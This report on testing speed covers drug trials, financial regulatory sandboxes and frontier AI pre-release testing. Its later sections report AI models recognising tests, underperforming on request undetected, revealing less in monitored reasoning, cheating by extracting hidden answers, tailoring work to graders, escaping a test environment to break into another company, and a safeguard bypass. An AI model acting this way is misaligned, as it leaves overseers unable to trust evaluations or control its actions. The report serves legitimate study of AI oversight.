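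The National Health Service recommended dexamethasone within four hours of the announcement, according to the University of Oxford, which ran the trial. The university also cites an estimate that the drug may have saved a million lives worldwide in nine months, though this depends on guesses about how many patients received it.

The hydroxychloroquine result came out on 5 June, 11 days before the dexamethasone result. In *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy*, Horby and Landray (2020) said the preliminary data ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths, and they immediately stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine. The same infrastructure therefore sped up the adoption of dexamethasone and gave doctors a reason to stop using hydroxychloroquine.

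RECOVERY didn't need a surrogate outcome because severe Covid kills within weeks and the hospitals were full of patients. Researchers can't do the same for Alzheimer's disease or early prostate cancer, where the outcome takes years to appear however many people enrol.

### When does a quicker test help?

A quicker test helps if the measurement predicts the benefit or harm that people care about. Remission in leukaemia is a good predictor, and the RECOVERY trial measured deaths directly. With aducanumab, nobody knew whether clearing plaque would help patients.

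An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose companies have 100 candidate drugs, of which 20 work. Each drug that works saves 100 lives a year once it is on sale, and each one that doesn't causes 20 deaths through side effects. The slow trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. A quick trial passes 80% and 10% with a strong surrogate, or 60% and 40% with a weak one.

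| | Slow trial | Quick trial, strong surrogate | Quick trial, weak surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until approval | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Good drugs approved | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Useless drugs approved | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Net lives saved per year on sale | 1,720 | 1,440 | 560 |
| Net lives saved within ten years | 8,600 | 12,960 | 5,040 |

The strong surrogate makes more mistakes than the slow trial but saves 50% more lives, because good drugs arrive four years earlier. The weak surrogate lets through twice as many drugs as the slow trial and saves the fewest lives. If a confirmatory trial as accurate as the slow one reports in year five, and the regulator withdraws the drugs that fail it, the weak surrogate's total rises to about 7,500 lives saved. That is still fewer than the slow trial saves, because the quick trial has already rejected eight good drugs.

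Budish and colleagues found that companies also choose projects to suit the test. If a weak surrogate leads them to develop drugs that improve the measurement without helping patients, the share of good candidates falls. If ten of the 100 candidates are good, six of those win approval on the weak surrogate, along with 36 useless ones. The good drugs save 600 lives a year, but the useless ones lead to 720 deaths, so patients would be better off with no new drugs.

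An AI evaluation suite also gives a quick measurement, so a government that pays for faster AI tests would be wise to fund checks of their results against what models do after release.

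## Do regulatory sandboxes bring products to market sooner?

Regulatory sandboxes probably help a few firms reach their first customers sooner, but nobody has shown how much time they save. The best-known figure, a 40% time saving, comes from a British regulator and measures how long officials take to decide on an application, not how long a product takes to reach the market. The evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money is better, but there is almost none on whether customers come to harm. AI sandboxes are too new to have shown results.

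Drug companies finish their trials before they ask for permission to sell, whereas firms in a regulatory sandbox ask first.

### From application to exit

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the world's first regulatory sandbox to applicants in 2016. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a firm now goes through these steps:

1. The firm submits a testing plan and explains why its product is new, how it would benefit consumers and why it needs the regulator's help. Staff take two to three weeks over a first check.
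2. A panel of senior officials decides, usually within 8 to 12 weeks.
3. An accepted firm gets a case officer and has about four weeks to prepare.
4. A firm that needs permission to do regulated business applies for a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test.
5. The firm tests the product on customers for about six months.
6. It leaves the sandbox and sends in a final report within three months. To continue without the restrictions, it has to apply again.

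A firm therefore waits 14 to 19 weeks for its first customer, plus however long the authorisation takes. By the end of the test, 40 to 45 weeks have passed. A firm that could have obtained full authorisation directly might have launched sooner without the sandbox.

The FCA can also waive a rule, give individual guidance or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. But it used restricted authorisation most in the first year, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Each test has its own safeguards. When firms tested automated financial advice, for example, qualified advisers usually checked what the software recommended. Another firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them most of the value, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case it couldn't keep that promise.

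Few firms get in. The FCA's *Theme 4* gives 142 applications for 2025/26 and an acceptance rate of 10%, which is about 14 firms.

### What the 40% measures

An FCA official said in a 2019 speech, *Deeds not words*, that firms in the regulator's innovation programme had come to market 40% faster than equivalent firms, or three months sooner. The FCA's evaluation published that day, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), supports the narrower claim that officials decided on applications from insurance intermediaries and payments companies in the sandbox in about 60% of the usual time.

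The samples were small, and the count excluded the weeks of help firms received before applying. Officials also had less to decide, because a restricted authorisation covers only a limited test. But many sandbox firms had unusual business models, which should take longer to assess, and some may have had no other way into the market.

Extra staff time could explain much of the saving. The FCA gave new asset managers similar help through a separate scheme, and decided on their applications in 102 days instead of 199. It attributed the faster decisions to the resources that it and the firms had put in. A regulator may therefore save as much time by hiring people to answer firms' questions as by running a sandbox. Most sandbox firms in a survey reported in Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* found the authorisation process daunting, so they could have used more of that help too.

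About two years after the first sandbox tests, 76% of the 24 firms that took part were still active in Britain, compared with 57% of the applicants the FCA rejected. This may only mean that the FCA picked stronger firms.

### Did the sandbox help firms or just select good ones?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing how much money firms raised. The FCA had admitted firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Firms in the later groups also passed the selection, so they served as a comparison group until they entered the sandbox. The main sample had 56 firms, and the analysis controlled for firm characteristics that don't change over time. A second analysis matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 outsiders of similar age, industry and location.

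In both comparisons, firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about three percentage points, from an average of 6%. The second figure is easier to interpret. It means firms raised money about 50% more often, which would bring in about 50% more capital, rather than 15%, if deals stayed the same size. Cornelli and colleagues calculated the 15% by adding one to every amount before taking logarithms, so that they could include the many quarters in which firms raised nothing. Percentages calculated this way depend on the units used for the money.

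The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years. It was larger for small and young firms, and smaller for those whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treat admission as a sign of quality and that case officers reduce firms' regulatory costs. Another version of the study, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), also reports better survival and more patents.

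Timing could still explain part of this. The FCA admits firms that are ready to test, and those firms may also be ready to raise money. Firms about to enter the sandbox had not been raising more than firms admitted later, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that sandbox firms did better than similar outsiders but no better after the sandbox than before it, which suggests that the FCA mainly selected good firms. The funding data covered only 38 sandbox firms, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

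They also found that after one start-up entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money. If the sandbox caused this, it increased competition well beyond the firms that took part. But the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were already growing. The FCA has also noticed established companies speeding up their own products as it helped newcomers, but could not show that one caused the other.

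### Harm to customers

None of these studies measured whether sandbox products harmed customers more or less often than other products. Cornelli and colleagues thought it was too early to tell. The FCA said in 2019 that it could not isolate its own effect on consumers. It had reviewed two firms that gave automated advice and found mostly good results, but those firms had come through its advice unit, not the sandbox.

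Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviews ten years of these schemes and finds evidence that they benefit participating firms, but no evidence on whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Financial Services* (2026), a critical fact sheet from a consumer group, adds that unrepresentative participants limit what regulators can learn from the trials. A six-month trial on a limited number of customers would in any case miss rare or slow harms, such as those from bad pension advice, which may take decades to show.

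### Being second

The first company with a new kind of product may wait longest for approval, because officials haven't yet decided how to judge it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found this for medical devices in the United States. Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. The delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

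Published guidance affected approval times more than the novelty of the technology, which made little difference. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had issued guidance on what an application should contain and how staff would evaluate it. After the guidance was issued, later entrants got approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Some of that may be due to the FDA's experience, since an agency that knows enough to write guidance can probably also review applications faster without it.

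Shared AI test standards could help followers in the same way. The leader might spend months agreeing with officials on how to test a medical AI system, and its rivals could then use the published test. By Stern's figures, a follower that applied a year after the leader would reach the market only five months behind. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a smaller gap makes a decisive race more dangerous. A smaller gap also leaves followers less time to learn from the leader's failures.

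A standard published before anyone applies would help the leader too. Companies would then have less reason to wait for a rival to deal with the regulator first. Whenever it is published, a standard saves waiting time only if a company needs approval from a regulator or a cautious customer.

### AI sandboxes in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. Under Article 57, the sandboxes are meant to speed up access to the EU market, especially for small firms, and to support legal certainty, innovation and learning by regulators. A company that completes a sandbox receives a report on its tests, and the bodies that later check the product must count the report in its favour to make the check faster. The company remains liable for damage, but authorities can't fine it under the Act if it followed the agreed plan and their guidance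 in good faith.

The sandboxes were due by 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to a European Parliament summary. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That was Spain, which has hosted 12 high-risk systems, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). *Unlocking Innovation* also counts a Danish scheme, which focuses on data protection. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that in August 2025, five other countries were setting up a sandbox, four had said they would and 16 had announced nothing.

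The EU's AI Office can now set up a sandbox for the whole Union, with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A sandbox would do little to speed up products for now, because the same amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. Until then, companies don't have to pass the checks that a sandbox is meant to shorten.

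In September 2025, US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask to have federal rules waived or modified while they test a product or offer it temporarily (Hendrix and Lennett, *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations*, 2025). The White House science office would run the scheme and coordinate with the agencies whose rules were affected. Congress would receive regular reports (Akin Gump, *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*, 2025). The Act was still a bill in January 2026 (Kraus, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, 2026).

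Utah stands out among the states, according to the Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development*. Since 2024, its AI policy office has been able to relax state rules or limit penalties for companies while they test products, but it can't waive federal law.

**Britain.** *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), proposed an economy-wide sandbox that would modify rules standing in the way of AI products. The version launched in June 2026 offers only advice to companies that use AI in legal services, leaves every rule in place and doesn't count as approval, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). The first 10 to 12 participants had until 27 September to apply and will get up to nine months of support (MLex's *Legal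 services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026)), so results are unlikely before mid-2027. Chancellor Rachel Reeves promised a law to create stronger powers in autumn 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*.

The FCA also has a "Supercharged Sandbox", where financial firms can test AI with better data and fast computers. This is closer to an engineer's sandbox than to a regulatory one. It received 132 applications for its first round and supported 23 firms.

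| Scheme | Relaxes rules? | Main help with testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Only protection from fines | Supervised tests and a report that speeds up later checks |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Yes, federal rules | Permission to try a product under a waiver |
| Utah's programme | Yes, state rules | Permission to try a product under an agreement |
| AI Growth Lab, as launched | No | Advice from several regulators |
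| AI Growth Lab, as first proposed | Yes | Monitored use under modified rules |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | No | Data, software and computing power |

### Waiving a rule or meeting it sooner

Schemes that improve testing and schemes that waive rules can both bring a release forward. In the testing-time model, better test evidence lets a developer meet a fixed standard sooner, while a waiver lowers the standard.

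Supporters of waivers say that old rules block useful products for no good reason. The trade body techUK welcomed the prospect of time-limited exemptions in *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* (2025). Evidence from medical devices gives this view some support. Rogers (2023) found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain types of device, companies developed more and better technology and new firms entered the market. But those were established types of device that regulators had had time to understand, whereas AI sandboxes are mostly for new products.

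Critics would rather help companies understand the existing rules than waive them. Responsible AI UK, a research programme, told the British government never to suspend laws that protect rights, workers or consumers, and warned of "risk washing". In *The Sandbox Paradox*, Knight and Mitchell worry about competitors outside the sandbox, who must follow rules that a rival is exempt from. In a race, those competitors would have good reason to demand the same waiver, so an exemption meant for one trial could spread.

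The case for supervised testing without waivers is stronger, because tests sometimes change the product. About a third of the firms that tested in the FCA's first group significantly changed their business model before a wider launch. A regulator can also stop a small trial before many people depend on the product.

Supervised testing has its own problems. With national sandboxes across the EU, companies may choose the most lenient one, which Ahern (2025) calls "sandbox arbitrage". People may also mistake admission to a sandbox for approval. The FCA discourages firms from applying just to get its endorsement, but the investors in Cornelli's data seem to have treated admission as an endorsement. An AI company could use its admission to reassure customers before it had any test results.

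Sandboxes may save more time in total for firms that never enter them than for firms that do. The FCA keeps each firm's information confidential, but it has turned some of its advice to individual firms into general guidance. If Stern's results carry over, that guidance could shorten the wait for every later applicant, while the sandbox admits about 14 firms a year.

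## How long do frontier AI companies test a model before release?

Frontier AI companies now seem to test the final version of a model for days or weeks, whereas OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before its release in 2023. Much of the work now happens during training, so a short final test doesn't prove that a model got less testing. Automation has probably done more to let companies release models often than to shorten the work on each one. Companies rarely publish the start and end dates of their testing, so the best evidence that testing time has shrunk comes from outside testers, who complain that they get less time.

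A firm in the FCA's sandbox agrees its test plan with a regulator. American AI developers mostly set their own timetables.

### From training to launch

Anthropic described its testing process when it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. (It gave vetted organisations the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1.) During training, engineers saved copies of the model, called snapshots, and tested several. Some were "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic bases its final judgement of risk on the version it plans to release and on the trend in earlier snapshots.

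The slowest tests involve people. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, five biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease.

The card says in one place that all the risk evaluations used the final snapshot, but later explains that the people in these exercises generally used an earlier one. Testing an earlier snapshot lets slow human work run alongside training, so it need not delay the launch. But the experts then judge a slightly different model from the one the public gets, though Anthropic considered the snapshot representative.

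Anthropic's staff also used the model before its release, with automatic monitoring for misbehaviour. The company ran most of the tests itself. It considers outside testers' findings but makes the launch decision on its own.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. After an incident during testing in July, it had added a required round of testing before internal deployment. Astra had to pass "blocking" tests of its behaviour and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. In this case, better testing added a step and probably some delay. OpenAI's safety group still only makes a recommendation to the company's leaders about the public release.

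Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for checks throughout a model's life for abilities that could cause severe harm. Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing for weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation. A Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, one of the council's two chairs is the laboratory's chief operating officer, who helps run the business.

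Staff have to judge whether a model's test scores put it over a risk threshold, because the tests have no pass mark. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its "Critical" level for hacking if, among other possible criteria, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card, complains that such decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes" and asks what score would have triggered the next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with most of Anthropic's decisions, but not with its finding that the model stays below the threshold for speeding up AI research. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. METR, an independent testing group, had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9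 times at the company, and possibly as much as three.

When leaders use their own judgement to decide when to release a model, a better test leads to an earlier release only if its results persuade them. They can also interpret an ambiguous result in whatever way suits the launch date.

### Known test periods

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week, though the company denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers would get less than a week to test OpenAI's o3. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would miss abilities that take that long to find, unless testers have since become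 much faster.

METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release (METR, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) and released it to everyone on 13 October. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic had at most about three months to finish training the model and test the final version.

| Date | Model | Period | What the figure counts | Source |
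|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 months | OpenAI's safety work, including changes to the model | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 week | OpenAI's safety tests | Washington Post |
| April 2025 | o3 | Under 1 week | Time for some testers | Financial Times |
| July 2026 | Several, unnamed | Days, formerly weeks | Time for some outside testers | Axios |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | At most 3 months | Newest training data to release | Anthropic |
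| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | METR's access | METR |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 13 days | Announcement to general release | Kavukcuoglu |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show that testing time fell from six months to ten days. The GPT-4 figure includes fixing faults, which can take longer than finding them, while METR's ten days cover one outside group's study of one question. Most of Google's testing could have happened before its 13-day period began, so that figure doesn't measure testing time.

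The fairest comparisons come from testers' own past experience. The Financial Times' sources said their testing time had fallen from months to days, and some of Axios's sources said theirs had fallen from weeks to days. Testers have an interest in asking for more time, and those with complaints are the most likely to talk to a journalist. Still, two groups of testers described the same change 15 months apart.

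A company may test a model before release but publish the safety report later or not at all. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments. Google said it had completed "development" and "assurance" evaluations before the release and that a report was coming. Fortune also reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a company skipped tests, but outsiders can't check without one. By 2026 all three companies were publishing long reports with their main releases.

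### What outside testers get

METR's assessments in 2026 show how much access varies, and how much control the companies keep over what the public learns:

| What METR assessed | What it had access to | Control over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
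| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model for ten business days; METR set it five tasks | Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off the result |
| AI's effect on research at Anthropic, October | Non-public information about the company's research | Anthropic could redact such information, and METR could disclose that it had |

METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk from the October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason in a race, but the redactions also prevent readers from checking how METR reached its conclusions.

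Access and scope also limit what testers can learn. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage, so they can't run large tests in the days they have. A tester with two weeks and a tight cap may learn less than one with three days and no cap. METR called its work on Opus 5.5 preliminary and did not try to assess whether Anthropic was complying with its policies or how well the model behaved.

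Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, explained these limits to Axios. Companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side" and may not be invited back if they ask for another month.

Waiting until after release to test a model doesn't solve the problem, because safeguards that stop criminals can also stop independent testers from finding out what the model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that when several organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5 after its release, the model refused some of their questions, or Anthropic's safeguards passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming test, this happened every time.

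### Has automation shortened testing?

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI presented automated tests as its way of keeping up with more frequent model improvements. Experts would also do "deep dives", partly to check that the automated tests measured what they should. By this account, the automated tests were a response to faster releases.

Anthropic released six models in five months in 2026, or one every 31 days on average. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 by 22 September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November. At that rate, a company that spent six months testing each model would have about six in testing at any time.

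Frequent releases also strain outside testers. If METR spent two weeks on every model from three companies that each released models as often as Anthropic, it would have to run one or two evaluations at a time all year.

Automated tests can check far more of a model's work than people could in such a short time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra worked through more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind OpenAI's staff give its agents. A person checking 20 a day would need about 11 years. A test of that size has a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs on average once in every 18,000 tasks, provided the tasks are independent and the software recognises the fault.

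OpenAI also trains AI models to attack its other models. It uses their attacks first to make a new model more robust and then to test it. In one set of tests, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of the training data, which made it harder for the new model to pass by recognizing tricks from its training. In a separate test by Gray Swan, an outside company, attackers with up to 15 attempts per scenario hijacked the model in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27% for the previous model.

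Automation therefore seems to have kept test coverage from falling as releases became more frequent, and coverage has grown in some areas. Without automated tests, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to release fewer models, test each one less, or hire many more testers. Automation has sped up deployment if they would otherwise have released fewer models, and has made the same pace safer if they would have tested each one less. No company has published the internal records that could show which they would have done, and the answer may differ between a small update and a model like Astra.

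Some of the help with testing now comes from the model being tested. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that staff working under time pressure had used the model to fix the software testing it and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a badly behaved model could exploit this role. The system card for Fable 5.1 includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour. Such a review could catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent.

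Companies find some errors in their published test results only after release. On 22 September, 19 days after launching Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a medical test because it had set the test up wrongly. Anthropic also corrected its Fable 5 card after release, in one case because the card described a change in grading that Anthropic had not yet applied. These errors are at most weak evidence that the companies hurried, since neither concerned a dangerous ability and companies that hid their errors would look better.

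### Tests that wear out

A test is "saturated" when models score so well on it that it can no longer tell a better model from a worse one. Companies now report this often:

- Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range that the company associates with a higher level of risk, but the test appeared saturated and used simulated people, so Anthropic declared the result inconclusive.
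- Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can get around the screening of DNA orders, because it increasingly doubts that the scores reflect real ability.
- OpenAI dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, since recent models had saturated them. On a related test, Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

A saturated safety test is quick to pass, and passing it provides almost no evidence that a model is safe. In the testing-time model, k has fallen close to zero, however much the test cost to build. AI testing infrastructure therefore becomes obsolete much faster than a missile range, and a government that pays for an evaluation suite should expect to pay again within a year or two.

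The pace of releases limits the time available to replace tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that models were becoming harder to measure on the abilities that matter for AI research. OpenAI still built several new tests between the end of Astra's training and its launch. A model is less likely to have trained on new tests, but people have had little time to find their flaws.

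### Models that recognise a test

Recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave better than in ordinary use. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this test awareness and on deliberate underperformance, where a model hides an ability. OpenAI lists test awareness among the limits of its findings on Astra.

Running more tests doesn't fix the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 0.1% of tests. If they run ten times as many, they will measure that 0.1% more precisely but still underestimate how often the model misbehaves in real tasks, like the developer who overrates its test.

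Testers try to detect this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which works only if the model writes down the relevant parts of its reasoning.

In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having software judge the models' written reasoning, but it also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. Tests based on what the models did are more convincing. In one, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier but forbidden way to cheat. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55% of attempts, and Astra in none.

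OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when testers told it to. A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks that ability. The finding doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted, and Anthropic found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming in its monitoring.

Cheating can distort scores in the other direction. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. Telling real successes from false ones takes human judgement, so cheating slows testing while companies are giving testers less time.

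### Tools, small steps or competition?

Better tools explain at most part of why testing has become shorter. If they were the only reason, testers would finish early, but outside testers report running out of time and access before they finish. A company's better internal tools explain how it can test a model every month, but not why it gives outside testers days instead of weeks.

A company can reasonably spend less time testing a model that barely differs from the last one. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 does not advance the company's frontier (*System Card*, 2026), and made a similar judgement about Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026). For models like these, Anthropic may skip its most laborious tests, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous work, because the results are unlikely to change its view of the risk. Biologists who had tested the previous top model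 rated even Fable 5.1 no more helpful.

However, small changes from one model to the next can add up. In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to match their results without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Opus 5.5, about seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. Mowshowitz doubts that comparing each model with the previous one will reveal in advance when a model becomes truly dangerous. Companies could guard against this gradual buildup by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the full set of tests.

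OpenAI called Astra a significant advance in hacking ability and its first model to reach the Critical level, and it added tests and safeguards. This is consistent with companies testing more when a new model is a larger advance, though OpenAI added them after a public embarrassment.

Competition is the best explanation for why testing time shrinks even for important models. Axios describes companies racing to market, and the Financial Times' sources blamed competitive pressure in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved the company's right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. However, the evidence is mostly testimony, and rising computing costs could also explain the caps on how much outside testers can use a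 model, since their tests take up computers that a company could use for customers or training.

These pressures all affect testing in the weeks before a launch, which may be the wrong time for outside tests anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, argues that a badly behaved model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If outsiders tested snapshots during training, as Anthropic's biologists did, they could have months to test without delaying the launch. But companies would have to show them unfinished models, which are among the secrets they most want to keep from rivals.

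## What has made AI companies hold a model back?

Accidents, government orders and companies' own test results all held AI models back in 2026, but rarely for long. Most of the known training pauses lasted days or weeks, and companies kept launching models around the same time. The new state laws on advanced AI require developers to publish reports but don't let officials stop a release because a model is dangerous. Hobbhahn worried about harm during internal tests, which has now happened and led to the year's best-known pauses.

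### Withholding a finished model

The first famous case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps, and released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had already published their own copies by then, so waiting longer would have achieved little.

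On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Only a closed network of partners received it, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic thought AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. On 9 June it released a newer model in two forms, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Everyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

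The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Without those safeguards, it would presumably have kept Fable 5 from the public as well. This is one of the clearest cases of safety work enabling the release of a more capable system.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

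On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. Anthropic could no longer serve foreign nationals, even inside the United States. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also demonstrate the same exploit.

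The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the case for intervening. Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 differed from it only in having safeguards. If people could easily get past those safeguards, officials had reason to treat Fable 5 as a security risk.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this bypass was harmless, although the company chose the models and ran the tests itself. Officials may have had little more than the company's assurance that it was harmless on the evening they acted. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

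Nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How much does the bypass add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find it?

With such a scale, officials might have settled the matter in days or not intervened at all. They might also have acted sooner if the bypass had been worse. A better test could shorten a delay here by removing doubt, as with the ministry waiting for a certificate.

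### Pauses in training

Other pauses affected models still in training. They mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when software or another model judges that it succeeded. A model can learn to cheat for the reward, and companies train models on so many tasks that people can't check each one by hand.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two early cases. In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to tailor its work to please whoever was grading it. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month because engineers were producing them faster than the company could check them. It found problems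 in more than 10% of the tasks and put those back only after fixing them. In both cases, the company's own checks slowed development before any known harm to outsiders.

The summer's pauses came after harm had occurred. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It gave the break-in and a test result as its reasons.

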